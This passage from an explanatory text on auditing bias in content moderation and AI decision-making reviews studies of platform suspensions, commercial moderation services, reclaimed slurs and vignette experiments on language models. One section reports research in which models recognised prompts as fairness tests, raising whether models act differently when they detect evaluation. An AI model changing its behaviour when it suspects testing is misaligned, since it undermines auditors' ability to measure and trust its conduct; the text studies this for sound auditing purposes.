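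In seven other datasets, covering 2016 to 2023, conservatism was also associated with sharing low-quality news. The data came from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments. In one of the surveys, conservatives in 16 countries shared more false claims about COVID-19 than liberals. This makes it less likely that the difference in sharing was unique to the 9,000 accounts. But the datasets record what people shared, so they don't show how platforms treated those people.

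The gap in suspensions is therefore not evidence of political bias on its own, though Mosleh accepts that the study doesn't rule bias out. The main limitation is that link quality is only a proxy for the violations that led to suspension. As Reason points out, nobody outside Twitter knows exactly why it suspended these users. A user may link to a fake story to mock it, or post a threat that contains no link. The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias* adds that the pro-Trump accounts were more likely to be bots. In *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), a collection of researchers' comments, David Broniatowski notes that Twitter also removed 70,000 accounts connected with the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the U.S. Capitol in January 2021. Those removals took place during the study's nine months.

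If the Trump group committed violations that deserved suspension 4.4 times as often as the Biden group, equal treatment would produce roughly the observed ratio. If it committed them only twice as often, Twitter was harsher towards Trump supporters, and if eight times as often, Twitter was more lenient. The fourfold difference in links makes the first possibility plausible but can't establish it. Political orientation was "not a unique predictor of getting suspended", according to a caption from the study reproduced in Tech Policy Press' *New studies shed light on misinformation news consumption and content moderation*. Politics and link quality are so closely related in these data that either could explain much of the gap in suspensions.

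People can accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the outcome was fair. The researchers argue that reducing misinformation is a legitimate goal, which would justify the disparate impact on conservatives. Someone who thinks a platform shouldn't police misinformation would reject this. Broniatowski's own research found that Facebook removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine accounts. The policy concerned health and didn't mention politics, but it probably affected the right more because vaccine scepticism was more common there.

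### Matched comments on YouTube

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019), in *Bias Misperceived*, made a more conventional adjusted comparison. They had a collection of YouTube comments from January 2018 and checked in June which had disappeared. Their analysis covers 84,068 comments on 258 videos from 91 channels. On right-leaning videos, 4.20% of comments had disappeared, compared with 2.35% on left-leaning videos.

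The comments on right-leaning videos also contained more swearing, and viewers disliked these videos more often, which might mean they reported more of the comments. To adjust for such differences, the researchers estimated a *propensity score* for each comment, the probability that a comment with its recorded features would appear under a right-leaning video. They matched each comment with the two comments from videos of the opposite leaning whose scores were closest. The features included the video's views, likes and dislikes, the channel's extremeness, any fact-check of the video, and eight categories of words in the comment.

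After matching, the removal rates were 2.52% for right-leaning videos and 2.51% for left-leaning ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 0.16 percentage points. If the recorded features captured everything relevant, this interval would rule out all but a small average difference.

The recorded variables probably didn't fully capture how severe the comments were. One yes-or-no variable covers both ordinary swear words and racial slurs, so a comment that swears about the weather counts the same as one that uses a slur against a Black politician. The result also depends somewhat on how the researchers defined extreme channels. When they classified more channels as extreme, the difference between left and right grew to a statistically significant 0.37 points. They consider this too small to matter in practice, but it is about 15% of the average removal rate.

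The comparison also groups comments by the politics of the video rather than the commenter, so a liberal who heckles a conservative channel counts as part of the right-leaning group. If moderators were harsher towards conservative commenters wherever they posted, comparing videos would miss some of that bias.

The data also don't show whether YouTube, the video's uploader or the commenter removed a comment. To test whether this mattered, Jiang and colleagues assumed that commenters had deleted up to half of the missing comments themselves, and still found no political difference. However, they chose those comments at random. If uploaders on one political side deleted critical comments more often, the deletions could create a political gap or hide one.

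Comments that YouTube removed before January 2018 are missing. Knox and colleagues raise the same kind of objection to police records, which leave out people whom officers never stopped. If software removes the most obvious violations within minutes, a researcher who collects data months later will see mainly the slower and less obvious decisions. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) has a similar limitation. It uses comments collected about a month after the period it studies, around the presidential debate of September 2024, and acknowledges that these are only the "surviving" ones.

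Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, present the same YouTube results using two definitions of fairness. *Independence* requires equal removal rates for both sides:

P(removed | left) = P(removed | right)

*Separation* requires equal rates only among comments that are alike on *J*, the factors that can justify removal:

P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

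The data violate independence but are consistent with separation. The second conclusion depends on whether the channel's extremeness belongs in *J*, where the researchers included it. Comments on extreme channels disappeared about 50% more often than matched comments on centrist ones, and more of the extreme channels were on the right. If extreme channels attract more calls for violence, monitoring them more closely may be reasonable. But if YouTube removed harmless comments just because they appeared on those channels, controlling for extremeness would hide an unjustified burden on the right, much as controlling for diplomas would have hidden one on Black applicants in *Griggs*.

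### What moderation records leave out

Suppose a moderator must decide whether to remove a post that reads "See you tomorrow". The words are harmless as a reply to a dinner invitation, but they may be a threat if they appear above a photograph of someone's front door, or if the writer is a former partner whom a court has ordered to stay away. The account's history also matters, because a platform may warn a first offender but suspend someone who has threatened the same person before.

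A dataset of post texts contains none of these facts. The platform may have considered and kept them, considered and deleted them, or never collected them, and an outside researcher often can't tell which.

User reports are missing too, and they influence which posts moderators see. Suppose two groups each write 100 posts that break the rules in the same way. Users report 60 of Group A's posts and 30 of Group B's, and moderators remove half of the reported posts. They remove 30 posts from Group A and 15 from Group B, although they treat both groups alike. An organised campaign to report one group could cause such a gap, and better data on the posts themselves wouldn't explain it. The auditor would need to know which posts users had reported.

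The European Union's Digital Services Act provides some of the missing information. Article 17 requires platforms to give users reasons for moderation decisions, and the European Commission collects those reasons in a public database. In Jackson's collection, the policy researcher Anna Lenhart explained in March 2025 that each entry records the type of decision, the reason for it and how far it was automated. The database did not contain the content or accounts involved.

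A researcher could therefore use it to count a platform's automated harassment decisions, but couldn't sort them by the users' politics or ethnicity, and so couldn't calculate even a raw gap between groups, let alone adjust it for severity.

Article 40 is more promising because it lets researchers apply for platforms' own data to study systemic risks, including risks to freedom of expression. Lenhart gives political bias in moderation as an example of what they could investigate. But the right covers very large platforms, not every company that supplies moderation software. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Moderation* that it applied to Google but not to Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API, a widely used moderation service.

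Access is also of little use if the platform has deleted the evidence, so Jiang and colleagues recommend that platforms preserve the content they remove. Only about 3.2% of the YouTube comments disappeared during the study, so a random sample of 1,000 comments would include about 32 removals. Researchers would do better to draw separate samples of removed and remaining posts, and to request the images, conversations, user reports and account histories that go with them.

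### Testing five commercial services

An auditor can avoid some of these gaps by sending texts directly to a moderation system, since the auditor then knows exactly what the system received. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective API, using four collections of text that people had already labelled as hateful or acceptable.

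The table shows results for two of the collections. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with mostly explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and other implicit hate.

| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: acceptable texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
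| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

All five services missed more of the implicit hate. Some also performed much worse on texts about particular groups. In ToxiGen, a third collection made up largely of machine-written sentences, 400 examples were about Jewish people, and half of those were acceptable. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 acceptable ones.

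These error rates depend on the labels being right and on the texts about each group being equally difficult. To reduce that dependence, the researchers also ran an attribute-swap test, replacing words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority group and leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. This produced 25,738 pairs from simple templates and 9,190 from real posts. Most minority terms received higher hate scores than their counterparts, though some of the differences were small. The largest differences were for LGBTQIA+ terms. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

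The effect on decisions depends on the platform's cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, an increase of 0.24 would lead the platform to flag a post that would otherwise score 0.4, but not one that would otherwise score 0.1.

The scores may be higher partly because the words often appear in hateful text. In the real posts, people had labelled 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for minorities as hate speech. A model trained on similar data could learn to treat the word itself as evidence of hate speech. Similarly, a prosecutor might assume that a Black suspect has a criminal record because many other Black suspects do.

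However, the swapped word usually shows whom a post is *about*, not who wrote it. A service that gives "gay" a high score may silence gay people who write about their lives, but it may also catch more abuse aimed at them. The test therefore can't show how the service treats gay authors. Swapping the word can also change how serious a post is. "Go back to your country" is familiar abuse when said to an immigrant but means something different when said to a member of the majority. Hartmann and colleagues tried to limit this problem with mostly short, explicit sentences and neutral terms.

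They also read a sample of the services' apparent mistakes: 928 texts wrongly flagged and 1,086 wrongly passed. The services often flagged people who were responding to hate speech or reclaiming a slur. But in some cases the original label was wrong, not the service. Depending on the service, the two readers disagreed with the label in roughly 2% to 13% of cases and were unsure about another 9% to 18%.

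Results like these can also become outdated quickly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly sends text on 421 social issues to OpenAI and DeepSeek models and records what they refuse to repeat. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material related to Israel, without an announcement from OpenAI. An auditor who reruns a platform's old decisions on the current model could mistake such an update for a difference in treatment.

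### Reclaimed slurs

Missing context matters most when the same words can be either abuse or a sign of friendship. Members of some groups have *reclaimed* slurs used against them and now use them among themselves to express pride or closeness. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (the slur aimed at gay men). They recruited 21 raters from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities, mostly through organisations for AI researchers. For each post, the raters said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and then if the author did not.

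The researchers compared the share of raters who would report each post with the post's score from Perspective API. For posts containing the n-word, the average difference between the two was 0.42 when raters imagined a Black author, but only 0.14 when they imagined an author who wasn't Black. Perspective never scored any of these posts below 0.40. It received only the text, so it couldn't have scored the same post differently depending on the author.

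Some of the other disagreements had simpler causes. Perspective gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because the author used a British slang term for cigarettes that is also a slur. It also gave a high score to a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname. Knowing the dialect or the song would be enough to correct these mistakes.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, later used the same 300 posts to test possible replacements for Perspective, which is closing. They tested four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat). Each system either classified the slur as reclaimed or derogatory or gave an output that the researchers translated into those categories. They treated the raters' majority view as the correct answer.

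They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. Even 0.30 is low, because the raters considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed. A system that called half of the posts reclaimed would agree with the raters 50% of the time by chance, and would need to agree only 65% of the time to score 0.30. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero.

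WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers designed it mainly to screen requests to chatbots, so this result shows that it is unsuitable for social media posts but doesn't show that it fails at its intended job. Most of the other models date from 2024, and newer ones may perform better.

The researchers also tried giving the systems definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. This improved some systems' results but made Llama 3 and WildChat less accurate. They told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language didn't violate the policy. Its average estimate that a post broke the rules then fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It identified more of the reclaimed posts mainly because it had become less likely to flag posts in general.

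The low agreement may be partly because the raters and models judged slightly different cases in the basic test. The raters had to assume that the author belonged to the group when they decided whether a slur was reclaimed. The models' basic instructions didn't include this assumption, although the version with definitions did.

The raters also disagreed with one another. Chance and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On whether a slur was reclaimed, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The systems also matched the majority view best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. If six Black raters agree no more than chance would predict, another Black rater would probably also match their majority view poorly. The audit is therefore good evidence that these systems can't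 reproduce the labels, but weaker evidence that they interpret Black users' language less accurately than other people's. Perspective's uniformly high scores for the n-word are stronger evidence of that problem because they don't depend on how the raters resolved their disagreements.

### Who should rate severity?

An auditor could settle some of the raters' disagreements by finding more context. Two raters gave opposite labels to a post about women who "want a lemonade moment" because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements were about how much harm a word does, and interviews suggested that the raters' personal histories influenced their answers. Further investigation would not show which rater has the right attitude towards a slur.

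The choice of raters should depend on the purpose of the audit. An audit for disparate treatment tests whether the platform applied the same standard, good or bad, to both groups. Trained reviewers who know the platform's policy are a sensible choice for this, provided they see the full conversation and don't know what the platform decided. An audit for disparate impact must also assess whether the policy is justified, and the people affected by it may understand its harms much better than the platform's staff do.

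Suppose an auditor examines 100 removed posts from each of two groups and asks both kinds of rater which removals were wrong.

| Who judges the removals | Wrongful removals, Group A | Wrongful removals, Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers applying the platform's policy | 15 | 17 |
| Most raters from the author's community | 20 | 45 |

The platform made almost the same number of mistakes for each group according to the policy, but according to the communities, it wrongly removed more than twice as many posts from Group B as from Group A. Together, these results suggest that the problem lies in the policy and not in how moderators applied it. The auditor should report both, because a single set of "correct" labels would hide this.

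For political content, one option is a panel with equal numbers from each side, like the one that rated news sites in the Twitter study. Balance matters because, as Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson explain in Jackson's collection, a platform can follow fact-checkers' labels consistently and still pass on any bias in them. They find X's Community Notes more persuasive, since it attaches a correction only when users who normally disagree both find it helpful. Rand reports in the same collection that 67% more Republican posts than Democratic posts received such flags. This weakens the argument that biased fact-checkers explain the difference, but users still choose which posts to examine. Another contributor, Przemyslaw Grabowicz, suggests that the system could favour the right if right-wing users are more active, though he hasn't tested this.

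A politically balanced panel would be less useful for reclaimed slurs, because most of its members would have no experience of using them. Raters from the affected group know more, but the disagreements among the 21 raters show that a few people can't represent a whole community. It makes sense to recruit more of them and report how their answers were divided, not just the majority's answer. If 11 of 20 raters would remove a post, a platform's decision to leave it up is debatable rather than clearly wrong.

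Raters of reclaimed slurs also can't always judge a post without knowing the author's group. If a platform removes a white user's post containing a slur but keeps the same post from a Black user, it has treated them differently because of race, which would normally be disparate treatment. The defence is that the cases aren't similarly situated, because a Black speaker has a different relation to the word and to the people it insults. Many of the raters evidently thought this could matter, since they gave different answers when they imagined different authors.

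A platform that accepts this argument may not need to record its users' race. It could consider whether the writer is using the word about themselves, whether the people in the conversation are friends, and whether any of them has objected. Chance and colleagues found that self-directed use was among the best predictors of whether raters would report a post. These facts are imperfect substitutes for knowing who is speaking, but auditors can check whether a platform considers them, for example by adding them to test cases and removing them.

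## Vignette experiments on AI models

Adding a fact to a test case and then removing it is a simple vignette experiment that is far easier to run on a model than on people. In the train station experiment, each prosecutor judged only one version of one case. A model answers every request and has no memory of earlier sessions when a new one starts, so researchers can show the same model both versions of a case thousands of times instead of comparing different groups of readers. They can also test the system that makes the real decisions, so they don't have to ask whether volunteers resemble the people who declined to take part.

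That last advantage depends on testing the whole system. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) caution in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* that a company's programming interface may behave differently from the product its customers use, which can have extra instructions and filters. As in experiments on people, researchers still have to find suitable cases, choose a cue and consider whether the subject can tell that it is in a test.

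In an early 2023 example, Tamkin and colleagues varied demographic details across 70 high-stakes decisions. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as the standard demonstration that testing a model's decisions can expose disparities missed by grading its answers to questions.

### A search for 36 possible gaps

Later studies have reached conflicting conclusions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that models favour female and Black job candidates and penalise disabled ones, while other audits have found penalties against minority applicants. The studies used different models, cases, cues and questions, so comparing them can't show what caused the disagreement.

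Martin Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid suggested that the form of the question might affect which applicants models favour. Models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote 12 invented profiles for each area and attached 40 names that signalled race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked them in groups of four.

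The researchers sent 40,726 requests. For each area and type of question, they planned to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's, making 36 comparisons in all. Chance alone would produce about two significant results at the usual 5% level, so they corrected for the number of comparisons. No gap was significant after the correction. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, models shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.2). The train station experiment, by comparison, could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more.

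Applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher in the hiring ratings, about half the advantage Lukk had found, but this difference was not statistically significant after the correction either. The findings come from only 12 profiles in each area, so they are much more precise for those profiles than for job applications in general.

### What the test could have detected

Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis to see how small a disparity it could detect. A disparity of 0.50 means one group ranks half a place lower on average.

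| Disparity planted | Disparity recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 places | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 places | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 places | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 places | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis detected the two larger disparities but couldn't distinguish the smaller ones from zero. This mattered because the largest ranking penalty in Lukk's study was only 0.067 places. The researchers therefore collected another 12,000 ranked job applications and used an *equivalence test*, which checks whether a gap is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. They could then rule out a hiring penalty against Black names of more than 0.052 places. They could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty as large as Lukk's remains possible in both.

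Planting a disparity in the results tests the statistical analysis, but not whether the models associate the names with race, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure. A model that doesn't make this association will treat the applicants alike, even if it would have discriminated after reading an explicit racial label.

### Gaps that the test creates

The order in which applicants are listed can affect a model's rankings as much as their names do. In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places. The largest effect of race or gender was about half that size, although the data aren't enough to establish that position mattered more. Auditors should rotate the order so that each group appears equally often in each position. In real use, the order could itself create a disparity, for example if a system lists applicants alphabetically and one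 group's surnames tend to come early.

The same researchers also ran into the problem that vignette experiments are supposed to prevent. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants. But their schedule for pairing names with applications had assigned weaker applications to the Black names. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones assigned to White names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points. Charging records can have the same problem when one group's cases are more severe in ways the records don't show.

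Random variation between runs of the same request can also look like bias. Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups with the gap between two reruns. They show that the six-group gap will be about 2.25 times as large on average even if group makes no difference, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers tend to be further apart than two random numbers are. In an earlier draft, they had interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity.

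### When a model can tell it is in a test

A prosecutor who guesses that a study is about race may take extra care, and so might a model. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the request contained four copies of one application with names associated with different races, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options every time, and described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

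However, they also did so 89% of the time when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so they may have been reacting to the identical applications and not to race. In both versions, the models gave all four applicants the same rank, which the instructions allowed. These ties can't show how a model would choose between applicants who aren't identical, or whether recognising the test changed its behaviour.

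The researchers therefore based their ranking results on disguised comparisons. Each contained four applications of different quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that every race appeared equally often at each level of quality. When the models described these comparisons in their own words, they called only 2% of them fairness tests. When they chose from a list of options, they called 70% fairness tests, but they also chose that label for 74% of similar comparisons with no racial difference. Evidently, including "fairness test" in the list prompted the models to choose it.

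Auditors can make a test less obvious by showing a model one case per session. None of the models described a single application as part of a fairness test unprompted, although some chose that answer when it was listed as an option.

### Different cues for the same group

Most of these experiments use one cue, usually a name, and treat the result as the effect of race. Tonneau and colleagues checked whether other cues would lead to the same conclusion. They started with 501 questions from users seeking advice on health, pay or the law, and expanded them to about 14,400. They signalled that the user was Black or White through names, an earlier conversation or an explicit description. For a fourth cue, they translated the questions into African American English and compared them with the originals in standard English. Three models answered 14.8 million prompts in all.

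For each question, the researchers measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue. Under the same cue, the changes for Black and White users had an average correlation of about 0.98, while the changes from different cues signalling the same race had a correlation of only about 0.66. The pattern of answers therefore depended more on the cue than on the race it signalled.

A high correlation doesn't rule out bias, because a constant difference doesn't affect it. If a model recommended $5,000 less to every Black user, the correlation could still be perfect. The researchers therefore also compared average outcomes in nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of the nine, at least two cues showed racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Overall, 32.4% of single-cue comparisons went in the opposite direction from most other cues for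 the same model and topic. The majority isn't necessarily right, but an auditor who used only one cue could easily have reached a different conclusion about which group was at a disadvantage.

This is partly because some cues are much weaker than others. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of Black users from an explicit description, but only 9% to 36% from names, depending on the list, and 10% from dialect. A test that uses names may therefore find no gap because the model usually doesn't infer a race.

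Cues to group membership also carry other information. The model OLMo 2 never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet its answers showed larger dialect gaps than those of the other two models. It may have been responding to grammar or formality. If so, the gap would be closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment, because the model would be applying a rule about language that affects one group more. This distinction matters for moderation, where dialect is often the only cue a model receives. According to *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts in African American English as more toxic than their standard English counterparts.

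The best cues for an audit are those the system receives in normal use. If a police report states the suspect's race, an explicit label is realistic. If a moderation model receives only posts, the auditor should test dialect and perhaps usernames, and report the results separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend.

Two names for the same group can give different results. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two names for each combination of race and sex. In one experiment, Gemma 3 appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Most of the difference came from one White man, "Greg Baker", whose average rating was lower than anyone else's. The other, "Todd Walsh", received ratings similar to the other groups'. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the researchers might have reported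 a bias against White men.

### Results that depend on the settings and the date

Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models, using six medical cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. None of their 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction for all comparisons in the study. On the clinician's cases, no group's average pain rating differed from White men's by more than 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and a few differences of around ten percentage points remained possible. When the researchers corrected only for comparisons within each model, six differences were significant, all favouring Black patients.

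The choice of model made a much bigger difference. For the same White male patients, the share of responses recommending a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. The copy of Gemma 3 on the researchers' own computer recommended the high dose 6% of the time, while a higher-precision copy from an online provider did so 31% of the time. The software and prompt format also differed, so precision may not be the reason. An auditor who tests one copy of a model can't assume that the results apply to another.

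Results can also go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in name and university. Facchini made 248,400 calls to the models in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Of the four models tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available through the same service a year later. Providers had retired two of the others and withdrawn the third from that service.

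GPT-4.1's overall pattern of responses to gender, origin and education had changed significantly, even though the model name and prompts were the same. The advantage for graduates of elite universities fell to about four-fifths of its original size, but this change was not significant once Facchini allowed for differences between names. The cause is uncertain because the 2025 records don't confirm exactly which version of the model answered.

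Some findings lasted longer, such as models investing more in founders from elite universities, which happened in all 16 runs. But a regulator that relies on the size of an effect needs a recent measurement. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. Facchini proposes requiring a new audit whenever the model changes. An agency can avoid unannounced changes by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers.

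### Supplying the missing evidence

A model may rely on a group cue most when the important facts are unclear. In Guey, Zhang and colleagues' (2026) *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, 11 models assigned one of five priority levels to each call in 15 pairs of emergency calls. The two calls in a pair differed only in a detail about religion, gender or race. In the nine pairs where the right priority was unclear, this detail moved the assigned priority up or down by an average of 0.207 levels. In the six pairs describing violence in progress, the average was 0.015 levels.

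The direction of the effect depended on the situation. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag by 0.385 levels but lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233 levels.

These results fit the idea that models use group cues to fill in missing facts, but they don't establish it. An abandoned bag differs from a stabbing in many ways besides how clear the situation is. The models also gave all the violent calls the same priority, so a cue had little room to change the result.

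In a better experiment, the auditor would vary three things within each case: the group cue, the seriousness of the visible facts, and whether the model receives evidence that it normally lacks. Two options for each would produce eight versions of every case.

Suppose a moderation model normally receives only a post and the writer's profile name. An auditor collects posts that might be threats and writes a mild and a severe version of each, such as "You'll regret this" and "I'll hurt you for this". The missing evidence is the earlier conversation, which is sometimes friends joking about a football match and sometimes a real dispute. Within each case, the conversation is identical for both groups. The table gives invented removal rates for these posts.

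| Wording | Earlier conversation | Removed, Group A | Removed, Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Left out | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| Severe | Left out | 62% | 74% | 12 points |
| Mild | Included | 34% | 35% | 1 point |
| Severe | Included | 66% | 67% | 1 point |

The 12-point gap falls to one point when the model can read the conversation. This suggests that the model had been inferring severity from the cue, perhaps by assuming that Group B's conversations were more hostile. If the gap had stayed at 12 points, that explanation would be much less likely, and the model might instead have been applying a stricter standard to Group B or making an assumption that the conversation doesn't address.

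In both situations, the original gap is disparate treatment, like that of a prosecutor who assumes that a Black suspect has a criminal record. If the gap disappears, the platform can reduce it by giving the model the conversation. Otherwise, the platform needs to change the model or how the model uses the group cue.

By varying the wording, the auditor can compare the effect of group with the effect of severity. Severe wording raises the removal rate by 32 points for each group, so without the conversation, belonging to Group B has about three-eighths as much effect as switching from mild to severe wording. The auditor can also check whether the gap occurs only in less serious posts.

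#### Avoiding misleading results

The gap could shrink simply because the new evidence makes every decision obvious. If all the conversations were friendly, the model might remove almost nothing from either group. In the example, mixing jokes and disputes keeps the overall removal rate near 50%, so a gap could still appear.

Auditors should describe the facts that make a case serious instead of giving the model a severity score. Young and Matthews initially included the patient's own pain rating in each case. Two models repeated that rating in every response, and two others did so in 61% and 83% of responses. This would have hidden any bias in how the models assessed pain, so the researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of the patient's behaviour.

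Longer cases might also draw a model's attention away from the cue. To check, the auditor can add an irrelevant conversation of the same length. Morla and colleagues used a similar control to separate the effect of asking a model to reason from the effect of a longer prompt. If the irrelevant conversation also eliminates the gap, missing evidence probably didn't cause the gap.

If the gap persists, the auditor should check that the model used the conversation by testing whether the model removes more posts when the conversation shows a real dispute than when it shows a joke. Asking the model to explain its decisions is a poor substitute for this check. In their work on reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang found that adding definitions changed models' explanations more than their decisions.

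*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) measured how strongly models' internal activity represented a user as an expert. Stating that the user worked in the relevant occupation usually reduced demographic differences in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B. These differences were in internal activity, not decisions, but the mixed results are a reason to test each model instead of assuming that more relevant information will reduce differences between groups.

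### How many cases a test needs

The sample-size rule used earlier for the train station experiment also works here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap when the model removes about half of the posts, an auditor needs

*n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.8² / 0.05²

or about 1,570 independent cases in each arm of the experiment. Detecting a change in the gap takes more, because the auditor has to estimate two gaps and subtract one from the other. For a five-point change, each of the four combinations of group and conversation would need about 3,140 cases. For the 11-point change in the example, about 650 would be enough.

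An auditor can reduce these numbers by giving the model the same case under both cues. Gao, Jiang and Yan explain in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) that only the pairs with different decisions then provide information about the gap. If the model removes only Group B's version in 10% of pairs and only Group A's in 5%, the gap is five points, and the auditor would need about 470 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

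Running one case thousands of times doesn't create thousands of new cases. It gives a very precise estimate for that case, but the model may treat others differently. Suppose the true gap varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model's answers are otherwise as random as a coin toss. If an auditor runs both versions of *k* cases *r* times each, the standard error of the average gap, in percentage points, is

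SE = √[20² / *k* + 71² / (*k* × *r*)]

The 71 is the standard deviation of the difference between two coin tosses. More runs reduce only the second part of the formula.

| Different cases | Runs of each version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.3 points |

Running 20 cases 50 times each and running 1,000 cases once each both require 2,000 requests, but the larger set of cases gives a much more precise result. Young and Matthews also had too few cases, with only six original ones. Even if all six had shown a gap in the same direction, the smallest possible *p*-value was 2/64, or 0.031, which would not have been significant after their correction for seven comparisons. Running each case more times would not have lowered that minimum.

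Analyses also need to account for names being reused across calls. When Facchini treated every call as independent, the fall in GPT-4.1's preference for elite graduates was statistically significant (*p* = 0.029). Accounting for all the calls using the same 36 names raised the *p*-value to 0.585.

### From invented cases to real ones

Even a very large experiment of this kind can't show how often its cases arise in real use. Suppose the 12-point gap appears only in posts that might be threats but are missing context. These posts would add about a quarter of a point to the platform's overall gap in removals if they made up 2% of each group's posts, and almost five points if they made up 40%.

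The experiment also can't show whether the groups' real posts differ in severity, because the auditor has made the test cases equally serious. The results in the table would be the same whether group B posts more real threats, fewer, or the same number. The auditor would need to examine real posts to find out.

When researchers draw test cases at random from real files, each kind of case appears about as often as it does in the caseload, so the average gap in the experiment estimates the average gap across the caseload. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used real applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district. They found moderate race and gender disparities, largely regardless of which application materials the models received. Because the applications were real, these results are more relevant to that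 district's hiring than a test on a dozen invented résumés would be.

But real files can contain more group cues than the auditor intends to change. If a Black applicant's letter mentions a historically Black college, replacing the applicant's name with one typical of White Americans won't make the model infer that the applicant is White. The mixed cues could hide a real gap in treatment. Removing every cue isn't a good solution either, because some cues are also relevant facts.

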